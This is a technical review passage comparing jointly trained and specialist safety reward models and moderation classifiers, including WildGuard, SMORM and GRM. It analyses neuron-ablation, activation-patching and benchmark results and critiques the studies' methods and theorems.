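Tanwar and Atanasova also ask how much of the specialists' behaviour survives joint training. They take the test items that at least one specialist gets right and measure the share that the mixed model also gets right, which is called behavioural retention. It averages 0.62 on the harmlessness tests and 0.57 on the helpfulness tests, which they regard as low.

Retention is only slightly higher than it would be if the mixed model's errors were unrelated to the specialists' errors. In that case, the mixed model's accuracy on those items would equal its accuracy on all items, which is about 61% for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness.

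On each harmlessness test, retention nearly equals the mixed model's accuracy, so low retention here mostly reflects low accuracy. Retention is 0.33 on Do Not Answer, where accuracy is 31.2%, and 0.86 on the unsafe XSTest prompts, where accuracy is 86.1%. The two are close because one specialist nearly always refuses and the other nearly always answers, so at least one of them is right on almost every item. Suppose at least one specialist is right on 95 of 100 items and the mixed model is right on 64 of the 100. Its retention can't be higher than 64/95, or 0.67, however much it kept from the specialists' training.

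The difference is larger on some helpfulness tests. Retention is 0.40 on Factuality, where accuracy is 27.2%, and 0.39 on Precise instructions, where accuracy is 22.6%. Mixed models may have kept part of what the specialists learned on these tests, or some items may be easy for all three.

Even when a specialist and a mixed model both rank a pair correctly, the mixed model's scores lie closer to zero. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as weaker calibration and smaller confidence margins. The absolute level of Bradley–Terry scores means little, but a narrower spread suggests smaller score differences between responses.

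Smaller margins may be appropriate for a less accurate model. The mixed version of SmolLM2-135M ranks 64.4% of its HH-RLHF test pairs correctly. If it gave every pair the same confidence, the calibrated margin would be log(0.644 / 0.356), or 0.59. For the helpfulness specialist, at 70.3%, it would be 0.86. The specialists' second pass through the data may also have widened their margins, since the loss keeps falling as the gap on a correctly ranked pair grows. The distribution of scores alone can't show which model is better calibrated.

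### Selecting and removing neurons

To explain the behaviour, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the neurons, which are the units in the feed-forward blocks of each backbone layer. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every piece of text. They ran the helpfulness data through the helpfulness specialist and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. They did the same for the harmlessness specialist and the mixed model, using each model's own data. Most of the selected neurons were in the last third of the layers.

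They then tested the lists by setting the selected neurons' activations to zero (ablation) while the model scored a response. In the harmlessness specialist, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on the unsafe XSTest prompts and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the safe ones. In the helpfulness specialist, it fell from 91.4% to 70.1% on the safe prompts and rose from 11.5% to 27.5% on the unsafe ones. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support their specialist's objective and often hinder the opposing one.

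But all four numbers moved towards 50%. Damaging a scorer that nearly always picks the refusal makes its choices more random, so its accuracy falls where refusing is right and rises where answering is right. In each specialist, ablation moved 22 of the 25 average scores closer to chance. The gains on the opposing objective therefore don't require neurons that inhibit it.

Comparisons with other lists of neurons don't settle the question either. Zeroing the most active neurons did more damage than zeroing random ones or those whose activations had changed most from the pretrained backbone. That would be expected anyway, because zeroing a large activation disturbs the network more than zeroing a small one.

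Another check replaces the selected activations with their average value instead of zero. In the mixed SmolLM2-1.7B, zeroing cut HH-RLHF accuracy from 73.2% to 48.4%, but averaging left it at 71.7%, so much of the damage in that model may come from the unnatural zeros. In the mixed GPT-2 medium, however, averaging reduced accuracy further than zeroing did (to 27.4% compared with 48.6%). Results with averaging also varied widely between seeds in most models. How important the neurons appear depends heavily on how the experimenter removes them.

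### How much the two lists overlap

About half of the neurons on the helpfulness list are also on the harmlessness list. Tanwar and Atanasova call these "shared neurons" and find the overlap surprising because the two specialists behave so differently.

Two random lists, each containing 10% of the neurons, would overlap by 10%. But most of the selected neurons are in the late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If all of them were in the last third, each list would cover 30% of the neurons there, and two random lists would overlap by 30%. An overlap of 50% is still clearly above that.

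The study also reports that shared neurons make up an average of 4.75% of all neurons. This is consistent with an overlap of about half, since each list contains 10% of the network's neurons and 4.75% is 47.5% of that. If "overlap" meant the shared neurons' portion of the two lists combined, it would be only 31% (4.75 out of 15.25). The shared neurons are nearly half of each list, though describing them as under 5% of the network makes them sound rare.

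The overlap may have little to do with safety judgements. Both specialists start from the same pretrained weights, and a neuron that is highly active in the original backbone will probably stay active after either kind of training. There is no comparison with a list from the original backbone, or from a reward model trained on an unrelated preference. If those lists also overlapped with the harmlessness list by 50%, the shared neurons would just be the most active ones in the network.

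Chen, Wang and colleagues made part of this comparison earlier, for policies, in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024). They trained versions of Llama 2 on different preference datasets and ranked the neurons for each preference. The rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly, while those for other preferences correlated much less with either. Training the same backbone therefore does not fully explain the overlap between safety and helpfulness in that setting.

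Tanwar and Atanasova next removed three groups of neurons, each roughly 5% of the network, from the mixed models.

| Neurons removed from the mixed models | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Only on the harmlessness list | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Only on the helpfulness list | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

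The shared neurons matter more to these models. Tanwar and Atanasova call this strong evidence that interference inside shared neurons is a key reason mixed models do worse. But removing the shared neurons lowers average accuracy on both kinds of test, which would also happen if the two judgements benefited from the same features. A neuron that detects weapons, for example, could help with both. The experiment shows that the mixed models depend on these neurons, but it doesn't establish that the two judgements compete for them. Here too, 22 of the 25 average scores moved towards chance.

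Without the harmlessness-only neurons, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points on each of the six tests where refusing is right and rose by 9.7 and 6.2 points on the two where answering is right, so the average effect was small. General damage doesn't explain the two gains, because both scores were already above 50% and moved further from chance. These neurons seem to push the mixed models towards refusal. For a developer worried about over-refusal, they may be a more promising target than the shared neurons.

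### Patching activations from the specialists

Activation patching tests for conflict more directly than removing a neuron's activation does. The experimenter replaces the activation with that of the same neuron in another model given the same text. This works because the models start from a common backbone and their neurons still correspond. If the two judgements require different activations from a shared neuron, patches from the two specialists should have opposite effects.

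Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the patches with a direction score between −1 and +1. A negative score means the two patches tend to move accuracy in opposite directions, and a positive score means they tend to move it in the same direction. The score averages −0.50 for shared neurons over the eight harmlessness tests. It averages +0.38 for neurons on only one list, and either 0 or +0.37 for randomly chosen neurons, depending on which group they are a control for.

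This is the study's best evidence for conflict, because neither the random controls nor the objective-specific neurons show the same reversal. The evidence is limited to harmlessness, since the score for shared neurons averages about zero (−0.04) over the 17 helpfulness tests. The score also counts only the direction of changes, so −0.50 could come from large changes or tiny ones.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* measured the effects of swapping activations between language models trained with DPO on safety and on helpfulness, using the neurons that the two preferences share. In three comparisons, helpfulness activations made the safety-trained model more helpful by 2.1 to 9.3 points but raised its harm score by 2.8 to 9.7. Safety activations lowered the helpfulness-trained model's harm score by 8.3 to 12.9 points and its helpfulness by 1.1 to 3.5. The same neurons can therefore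 promote either helpfulness or safety, at least in policy models.

A reward model trained only on harmlessness scores refusals higher, and one trained only on helpfulness scores answers higher, so their activations should have opposite effects when the request is dangerous. A mixed model doesn't necessarily have to compromise between them, because it can use a high activation for dangerous requests and a low one for ordinary requests. Interference arises only where the model fails to tell the requests apart, or where the two judgements require different activations for the same text.

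### Conflict in the labels

That last case raises the problem of contradictory labels again, which can arise in HH-RLHF when similar requests appear in both halves of the dataset. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues argue that research has focused on algorithms and neglected this conflict within the data. They propose using reward models to estimate which training examples create conflict, and prove that an example reduces conflict exactly when it meets their criterion, reward consistency.

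A larger backbone should ease competition for weights, but it can't reconcile labels that disagree about indistinguishable texts, so the size results give some indication of how much the labels matter. On HH-RLHF, the mixed SmolLM2-1.7B was within about a point of its specialists despite training on each pair only once. Irreconcilable labels therefore probably did little harm on that dataset, and much of the smaller models' deficit may come from limited capacity or too little training. On Do Not Answer, however, even the largest mixed model did badly. The questions in that dataset may not clearly resemble either half of the training data, which would leave the model with no clear basis for applying one judgement over the other.

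All 54 reward models have a single output, so the study can't determine whether the deficit comes from the single score or from competition for the shared backbone. A model with two heads, trained on the same pooled pairs with each label applied only to its own head, could help distinguish these explanations. If the two heads matched the specialists after the same number of passes, the single score would be the likely cause. If they still fell short at every reasonable loss weight, competition for the backbone would be more likely.

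## Moderation models that judge prompts, responses and refusals together

Moderation classifiers come closer than single-score reward models to isolating the effect of sharing a backbone. Many give a separate answer for each judgement, and WildGuard's developers also trained a specialist model for each judgement on the same data.

### Labels instead of rankings

A moderation classifier assigns labels to a text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers use it to block harmful requests and responses, or to measure how often a language model refuses. It usually learns from single texts, each with a correct label, instead of preference pairs. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label, much as the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative log of the probability given to the annotator's choice.

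A classifier's output has a natural boundary between safe and unsafe, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks. A classifier can also judge a prompt before any response exists. But two safe responses have the same label even if one is much better, so training on these labels doesn't teach the classifier to rank them.

Moderation classifiers can share a backbone between tasks in the same way as reward models, with the same risk of gradient conflict. Experiments on classifiers can therefore show whether one pretrained network can learn several safety judgements without losing accuracy, but not whether a jointly trained reward model can still detect fine differences between good responses. The results also matter directly to developers who use a classifier's output as a training reward.

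### WildGuard's three judgements

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because harm labels can't identify over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes them.

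The training set has 86,759 items in 13 risk categories. Of these, 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Most of the items are synthetic, and the rest come from real conversations and earlier safety datasets. Some prompts make their request directly, while others are adversarial, meaning they use jailbreak tactics to get past a model's safety training.

The training data includes both a refusal and a compliant response for 17,821 prompts. About 41% of these prompts were harmless, so a refusal is not a reliable sign of a dangerous request. The team used GPT-4 to check the labels of responses from open models. On a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators 92% of the time for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

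For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, to read the prompt and response and generate all three labels as text, with no separate heads. The judgements therefore share the output layer as well as the backbone. Because the model generates the labels in sequence, it can also use an earlier label when producing a later one.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A classifier that flags 80 of 100 harmful texts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones has an F1 of 80. On the team's own test set, WildGuard scored 88.9 for prompt harm, 75.4 for response harm and 88.6 for refusal, which was strong for a small open model in 2024. GPT-4, prompted to do the same tasks, scored 87.9, 77.3 and 92.4.

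### The comparison with specialists

The team also trained three specialist models on the same training set, one for each judgement. The tests included WildGuardTest, which has 1,725 prompts and responses that three people labelled, and XSTest-Resp, which adds responses from several language models to the XSTest prompts.

| Judgement | Test | Specialist F1 | Joint model F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
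| Prompt harm | Average of five public benchmarks | 86.0 | 86.1 | +0.1 |
| Prompt harm | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 84.2 | 85.5 | +1.3 |
| Prompt harm | WildGuardTest, all prompts | 89.2 | 88.9 | −0.3 |
| Response harm | Average of four public benchmarks | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 |
| Response harm | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 67.2 | 68.4 | +1.2 |
| Response harm | WildGuardTest, all prompts | 74.8 | 75.4 | +0.6 |
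| Refusal | XSTest-Resp | 93.3 | 92.8 | −0.5 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 87.0 | 88.5 | +1.5 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest, all prompts | 87.3 | 88.6 | +1.3 |

Rao and colleagues write that joint training did better on every task except refusal detection on XSTest-Resp. Their figures also show that the model trained only to detect harmful prompts beat the joint model on WildGuardTest as a whole. The joint model did better on that test's adversarial prompts, so it must have done worse on the direct ones. If adversarial and direct prompts have the same weight in both models' overall scores, the single-task model scored about 93 on direct prompts and the joint model 91.7.

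Eight of the nine differences are 1.5 points or less. The results give one score per model, without error bars or repeated seeds, so some of these differences might disappear or reverse in another training run. The deficit on XSTest-Resp is only about two of its 449 responses. Seven of the nine differences are positive, which is encouraging, but the rows aren't independent tests because the WildGuardTest totals include the adversarial prompts.

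The gain of 6.0 points for response harm is much larger, and the extra prompts probably explain much of it. The response specialist can learn only from the 37,976 items with responses, while the joint model also learns from the other 48,783, which are standalone prompts. When Rao and colleagues removed 9,491 prompts that came from earlier human-written datasets, the joint model's average for response harm fell from 82.4 to 76.4, the same as the specialist's, although none of the removed items contained a response.

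Learning to judge prompts therefore seems to have helped the model judge responses, at least on benchmarks from outside the project. This positive transfer fits the argument that sharing helps most when one judgement has fewer labels than another. Joint training made little difference to judging prompt harm, where the specialist model could already learn from the prompts in all 86,759 items.

Training a joint model only on the 37,976 items with responses would test more cleanly whether learning each judgement helps with the others. Each item would have all three labels, so the joint model and the specialists would learn from the same texts.

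### Why these judgements fit together

WildGuard's labels describe different properties, so they cannot contradict one another. In the email example, the refusal can be labelled as a refusal and as harmless, while the informative answer can be labelled as compliant and as harmful. A model can predict all of these labels correctly, but a mixed reward model cannot satisfy opposite preferences on the same pair.

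The three judgements also use much of the same evidence. A classifier that judges response harm has to recognise what the user asked for and whether the response provides it. The second task is close to detecting a refusal.

Rao and colleagues measured how closely response harm and refusal are related by using older harm classifiers to detect refusals. They counted responses labelled harmful as compliance and responses labelled safe as refusals. MD-Judge, the best open classifier of response harm on WildGuardTest, reached an F1 of 85.7 on harmful prompts but only 55.5 on all prompts. A safe response to a dangerous request is usually a refusal, but a safe response to a harmless request may just be a good answer. A backbone that has also learned to judge prompts is better placed to tell these cases apart.

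Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on overlapping evidence, but a refusal can be good by one standard and bad by the other. WildGuard only has to detect the refusal, and the developer then decides whether refusing was right.

WildGuard's results provide only limited evidence about reward models. The classifier works partly because it leaves out the hardest choice, which is how much to penalise an unnecessary refusal compared with a harmful answer. A developer would have to make that choice to turn the labels into a reward, and good joint training on the labels doesn't settle it. WildGuard also doesn't rate how helpful a compliant response is.

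### More judgements and more formats

Newer classifiers use one backbone for many more judgements. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses an encoder, a network that processes the whole text at once and outputs scores instead of writing an answer. It classifies a text as safe or unsafe and labels kinds of toxicity (including hate speech), jailbreak techniques and harmful content. The full set has 996 labels, including some for harmless discussions of sensitive subjects.

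Opir takes the text and the names of the possible labels as input. Its encoder turns the text and each label into vectors, which the model compares to score each label. For toxicity, jailbreaks and harm categories, each label gets its own probability, so several can apply to one text.

The largest version of Opir averaged 80.5 on 12 safety tests, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. An Nvidia model with 8 billion weights had the highest average, 80.6, and WildGuard scored 76.5. Opir was faster than both, with a median time of 26 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 tokens, against 98 for the Nvidia model and 243 for WildGuard. However, Opir's training data included parts of the WildGuard and Aegis 2 training sets, which probably helped it on the matching tests.

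These results show that one encoder can handle many judgements well, but not that joint training improved any of them. Stepanov and Smechov don't compare Opir with single-task models trained from the same backbone on the same data. They did release two smaller models that only classify texts as safe or unsafe. The English multi-task model scored higher than its binary counterpart (80.5 against 62.4), but the multilingual one scored lower (68.6 against 72.0). The backbones and training data differ in both pairs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of joint training.

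*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shares a backbone across input formats instead of across judgements. The model always classifies whether its input is safe, but that input may be a prompt, a response, a conversation, or a record of actions by one AI agent or several working together. The team fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, an existing classifier with 600 million weights, on 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats.

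Average F1 rose by 45.1 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar agent records or safety policies. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, it fell by only 0.35 points, and the largest drop was about one point. Training on the new formats therefore did little damage to the classifier's existing abilities, though the fine-tuning data still included prompts and responses.

There is no control with a separate model for each format, so the closest evidence comes from removing one format at a time from the training data. Removing the single-agent records lowered F1 on the three unfamiliar benchmarks by between 1.1 and 4.3 points, but those records make up 47% of the training examples, so the model also had far less data. Removing any one of prompts, responses or conversations lowered F1 by less than 0.4 points. No removal improved any of the scores, which is a good sign for training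 on all the formats together.

The same study gives clearer evidence about combining losses. Pham and colleagues add two losses to the ordinary classification loss. A contrastive loss moves the vectors of the same case in different formats closer together if their labels match, and pushes other cases away. A calibration loss penalises the model when its confidence doesn't match how reliably it classifies the same case in other formats. The next table averages their results over the three unfamiliar benchmarks. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

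| Losses used in training | Average F1 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and calibration | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Classification and contrastive | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| All three | 68.7 | 7.9 |

Adding the calibration loss to classification alone reduced F1 by 7.5 points, but adding it to classification and the contrastive loss together reduced F1 by only 0.5 points. These are single scores without error bars, though the difference is large. It suggests that two losses may interfere on their own but become compatible once a third has changed the backbone. Testing safety judgements two at a time could therefore mislead developers about how the full set will behave.

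### Heads on a frozen backbone

One way to keep a new judgement from damaging an old one is to freeze the backbone before adding the new head. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SafeAtlas-VL* with a classifier for images, requests about images, and responses to those requests. The classifier has a severity head with five ordered levels, a category head for 15 kinds of harm plus "none", and three heads that imitate the verdicts of other safety classifiers.

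The imitation heads are useful because those classifiers often disagree. Wang and colleagues also used the disagreements to label the severity of requests and responses. A unanimous verdict placed an item at the safest or least safe level, and a mixed verdict placed it at one of the three levels in between.

During head training, the loss weights are 1.0 for severity, 0.2 for category and 0.2 for the average of the three imitation losses. The backbone is frozen and the heads share no trainable parameters, so each loss weight only scales the gradient for its own head. The category loss cannot make the severity head worse by changing the vector that both heads receive. If the backbone were trainable, the loss weights would affect the balance between judgements.

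Freezing the backbone also prevents positive transfer, because training one head cannot improve the backbone for the others. Each head can use only what the vector already contains. In the 8-billion-weight version, the vector contained much of what the heads needed. The imitation heads agreed with the original classifiers on 87%, 81% and 90% of items, and the category head was right on 76.7% of the benchmark items that had a harm category.

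The frozen backbone contained so much information partly because Wang and colleagues had first trained the whole model to write the severity, category and imitation labels as text. The judgements shared trainable weights during that stage, and any interference between them would remain after freezing. Separate heads prevent interference only in the second stage, which took about 20 hours for the largest model, compared with 24 hours for the first.

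Wang and colleagues report no control model trained on images, requests or responses alone, or on only one kind of label. Their main ablation tests the severity scale. Models trained on only the safest and least safe examples averaged about 68 F1 on 11 outside tests, compared with about 78 for models trained to output all five severity levels. The two-level models also had less training data, because the team discarded every example at the three middle levels. The result supports keeping borderline cases, but it doesn't show whether judging images, requests and responses together helped.

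### Auxiliary heads for rare harms

An extra head can also be useful solely for how it changes the backbone during training. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (Karki, Kafle and Ghimire, 2026) describes RAKSHAK, a classifier for chat messages in the online game World of Tanks. Its main head chooses among six labels, from harmless chat to extremism. Two auxiliary heads learn to detect threats and extremism alongside the main head, but the classifier doesn't use them after training.

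The original training set of 42,959 messages had only 60 threats and 24 extremist messages. Karki and colleagues added toxic comments from another dataset and 100 synthetic extremist messages, raising the totals to 538 threats and 124 extremist messages out of 59,284. At a batch size of 32, an extremist message would still appear only about once every 15 batches on average. The main head's loss therefore does little to train the backbone to distinguish extremist messages from others.

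The joint loss is

L = L(main) + 0.3 × L(contrastive) + 2 × [L(threat) + L(extremism)].

The contrastive loss brings messages with the same label closer together. The factor of 2 increases the auxiliary heads' influence on the backbone, so a missed threat or extremist message produces a gradient from its own head as well as from the main one. However, doubling the loss doesn't make the examples more varied, and the model could still memorise the few it has.

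A single-head control started from the same pretrained backbone as RAKSHAK and was trained on the same messages. It reached a macro F1 of 55.1 over the six labels, compared with 58.8 for RAKSHAK. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary heads because RAKSHAK was also trained with the contrastive loss and, for 5,000 messages, written explanations from a larger language model. Karki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these parts separately.

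They also don't report F1 for each label, so it is unclear whether RAKSHAK became better at detecting threats or extremism. Macro F1 counts all six labels equally, so a rise of 3.7 points could come from an improvement of about 22 points on a single label, which need not be one of the two rare ones.

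## Adding attribute ratings to a preference model

RAKSHAK's two auxiliary heads serve only to improve the backbone that the main head uses. Attribute ratings can improve a reward model's backbone in the same way. Zhang and colleagues studied this with SMORM (joint single and multi-objective reward model), the two-headed model used earlier as an example of mixing losses. They tested whether learning to rate qualities such as correctness makes a model better at predicting preferences, and the reverse. They released the work in July 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The scores and proofs discussed here come from the 2025 version.

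### Two heads and two datasets

SMORM's backbone turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector f(x, y). The preference head has one set of weights, w, and produces one score, w·f(x, y). The attribute head has a set of weights vₖ for each attribute k and produces one score per attribute. The joint loss is

L = average of −log σ(w·f(x, y₁) − w·f(x, y₂)) + average of Σₖ (vₖ·f(x, y) − ratingₖ)²,

where y₁ is the preferred response in a pair. The first average runs over preference pairs and the second over rated responses, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

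Most of the experiments use ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 20,000 responses that human annotators rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), used the same five attributes. Zhang and colleagues also use UltraFeedback, in which GPT models rated about 240,000 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

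Neither dataset rates harmlessness. Under the *HelpSteer2* (2024) annotation guide, a response gets the top helpfulness rating of 4 if it fully matches the spirit of the request, and 0 if it misses what the user wanted. Taken literally, the guide would give 0 to a refusal to explain how to build a bomb.

After training, the model can produce a reward in three ways. SMORM-F uses the preference head alone, SMORM-L takes the mean of the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the scores of both heads. The mean in SMORM-L is crude because it weights all attributes equally. With HelpSteer2's attributes, one extra point for verbosity raises the reward as much as one extra point for correctness.

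### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is meant to explain why SMORM-F works about as well as SMORM-M in policy training. It has four main conditions:

- The vectors from the backbone have a limited length.
- The vectors vary in every direction, so no part of them is redundant.
- Both heads have reached their best possible fit.
- The attribute ratings, taken together, correlate positively with the preference score.

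Under these conditions, every response satisfies

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. A response with a preference score of 2 then has an average attribute score of at least 0.7, and one with a preference score of 1 has at least 0.2. A higher preference score raises this minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a higher average. The proof also implies an upper limit, which is 0.8 for the second response, so the second response could still have the better attributes. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate c or ε for a trained model, and if ε is large, the theorem guarantees very little.

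The proof also treats the backbone as fixed. It would apply equally to an attribute head added to a frozen preference model, so it can't explain why training the heads together improves either of them.

The second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower squared error than training each one alone. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a dataset determines a model's weights. For example, if a backbone has a single weight and the preference pairs contribute an information of 4, the variance of the estimated weight is 1/4, or 0.25. If the ratings contribute another 5, the total is 9 and the variance falls to 1/9, or about 0.11. A more precisely estimated backbone makes the scores of both heads more precise.

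This argument requires that one set of ideal backbone weights suits both kinds of label, and that the remaining errors are random, so that they shrink as the data grows. Interference causes a different kind of error. If the best value of a weight is +1 for preferences and −1 for ratings, joint training may settle near 0. More data would make that estimate very precise, but it would still be wrong for both judgements. Separate heads make a common ideal more plausible, particularly in a large backbone, but the theorem assumes that one exists.

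The positive correlation condition rules out the conflict more directly. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that annotators usually prefer responses with higher ratings overall. But the correlation is negative if the preference labels record helpfulness, harmlessness is the only rated attribute, and most pairs in the dataset are like the email request. The first theorem does not apply in that case.

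Adding more attributes can hide the problem, because the condition concerns only the sum of their covariances with the preference score. Suppose these covariances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for four quality attributes and −0.6 for harmlessness. They sum to 0.6, so the condition holds, but a policy that raises the preference score would tend to become more harmful even as its average attribute score rises.

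In the second theorem, the sign of the correlation matters less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The information the ratings add is a sum of squares, so a negative correlation would also add information. The conflict would show up in the systematic error, which the proof sets to zero.

### The two heads compared with their specialists

For the main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues trained models from two open language models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The smaller dataset combines 40,000 preference pairs from the public Unified-Feedback collection with the HelpSteer2 ratings. The larger one combines 400,000 pairs with UltraFeedback. Each specialist was trained on either the preference pairs or the ratings alone. The table gives RewardBench scores for the specialist, then for the matching head of the joint model.

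| Backbone and data | Preference, safety | Preference, average | Attributes, safety | Attributes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 66.2 → 81.1 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 57.4 → 75.8 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, larger | 73.8 → 78.8 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 46.1 → 61.5 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 64.9 → 80.5 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 54.3 → 83.6 | 66.0 → 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 86.7 → 85.9 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 68.6 → 86.4 | 76.3 → 80.7 |

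With the smaller datasets, both heads gained between 14.9 and 29.3 points on safety and scored higher than both specialists. With the larger datasets, the preference head's safety score rose by only 5.0 points for Gemma and fell slightly for Mistral. This fits the idea that a second set of labels helps most when the first is small. But the source of the ratings changed along with the number of pairs, so either could explain the difference.

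The attribute head also lost accuracy on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench where the worse response is often deceptively attractive. With the larger datasets, its accuracy fell from 65.1 to 61.0 for Mistral and from 50.0 to 48.3 for Gemma. The preference specialists scored lower, at 52.4 and 38.0. Joint training therefore moved the attribute head's results towards the preference specialist's. This helped on safety, where that specialist was stronger, but hurt on Chat Hard.

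The size of some preference gains depends on which baseline scores are correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute their preference-only scores to *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), but the two papers list different safety scores for the 40,000-pair setting. Yang and colleagues list 59.9 for Gemma and 74.7 for Mistral, while Zhang and colleagues list 66.2 and 64.9. With Yang and colleagues' figures, joint training would add 21.2 points for Gemma but only 5.8 for Mistral. Neither paper gives error bars for these scores.

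### Sharing or more data?

Each joint model in these comparisons was trained on both datasets, whereas each specialist was trained on one. The attribute specialists scored between 46.1 and 68.6 on safety, which is unsurprising because they were trained only on quality ratings. The preference specialist scored higher in all four settings, so the preference pairs evidently contain more information about safety. Much of the attribute head's improvement may therefore come simply from adding those pairs to the training data.

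Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects in smaller tests with Llama-3.2-3B, where they trained both heads on the same dataset or on overlapping ones.

| Head | Preference pairs / ratings | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | UltraFeedback / UltraFeedback | 45.2 → 44.3 | 52.9 → 56.4 |
| Preference | Skywork80K / HelpSteer2 | 79.8 → 80.7 | 65.8 → 69.6 |
| Attributes | UltraFeedback / UltraFeedback | 41.6 → 54.2 | 50.0 → 56.3 |
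| Attributes | HelpSteer2 / HelpSteer2 | 44.8 → 52.9 | 51.3 → 56.8 |

In the Skywork80K test, the team kept only the HelpSteer2 items that also appear among the preference pairs, so the ratings added new labels but hardly any new text. The preference head's average still rose by 3.8 points. With UltraFeedback it rose by 3.5, nearly all from the benchmark's reasoning section, where the score went from 36.7 to 49.6. Safety scores changed by −0.9 with Skywork80K and +0.9 with UltraFeedback. The main experiment's large safety gains did not appear in these tests, which suggests that those gains depended on the additional responses. The comparison isn't exact, because the backbone is also different.

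The last two rows are a purer test of sharing because the preference pairs added no new information. Zhang and colleagues made them by summing each response's ratings and marking the one with the higher total as preferred. The attribute head still improved by 6.3 and 5.5 points on average. A ranking loss probably helps here because the benchmark tests ranking, while regression also trains the model to match the exact level of each rating. The safety scores rose from below 50% to 54.2% and 52.9%, hardly better than guessing between two responses.

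In RM-Bench's same-style comparisons, the two responses should have nearly equal complexity scores. In a model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings, the difference between their complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, while the better response scored only 0.08 higher on helpfulness on average. After joint training with 40,000 preference pairs, the variance was 0.11 and the average helpfulness lead was 0.43, so random errors about style were less likely to outweigh a real difference in quality.

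As a further control, a researcher could convert the HelpSteer2 ratings into preference pairs, pool them with the 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, and train an ordinary mixed model. If its safety score with Gemma also reached about 81, the extra responses would explain the gain. If it stayed near 66, the gain would be due to the separate attribute head.

The same problem applies to the paper's best-known claim, that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The smaller model averaged 89.0 and the larger one 88.8, but the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs. The larger model scored higher on safety, 92.8 to 91.6.

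Much of the small model's score also came from better aggregation weights. The team added a gating network, a small network that sets the weight of each attribute, and trained it on the preference pairs. With the same backbone and training data, the model averaged 79.9 overall and scored 83.6 on safety using a plain mean of the attribute scores, compared with 89.0 and 91.6 using the gating network.

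### Text generation as the second loss

The generalizable reward model (GRM) that Yang and colleagues propose adds a second loss without any new data. A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can damage useful features that the backbone learned in pretraining. Freezing the backbone prevents this damage but also stops it from learning. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 training pairs, the model with a frozen backbone ranked 63.8% of held-out Unified-Feedback pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training.

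GRM trains the whole backbone but keeps the language model's original output layer next to the reward head. The loss is

L = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the text-generation loss raises the probability of the preferred response. The backbone's vectors must therefore stay useful for generating text while they become useful for scoring it.

This version of GRM raised Gemma's accuracy on held-out pairs only from 72.1% to 73.2%, but on HHH-Alignment, whose comparisons come from a different source, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8%. GRM and the ordinary model are trained on the same pairs, so the gain comes from the second loss. SMORM-F reached 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, but it was also trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

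Whether SMORM-F or GRM scores higher on RewardBench safety depends on the setting. With Gemma and the smaller datasets, SMORM-F scored 81.1, well above the best GRM version's 72.5. With the larger datasets, a GRM version with a linear head scored 80.3 and SMORM-F scored 78.8. For Mistral with 40,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues report overall averages of 77.8 to 78.6 for GRM, which match or exceed SMORM-F's 77.8. Zhang and colleagues, however, list GRM's averages as 74.9 to 76.4.

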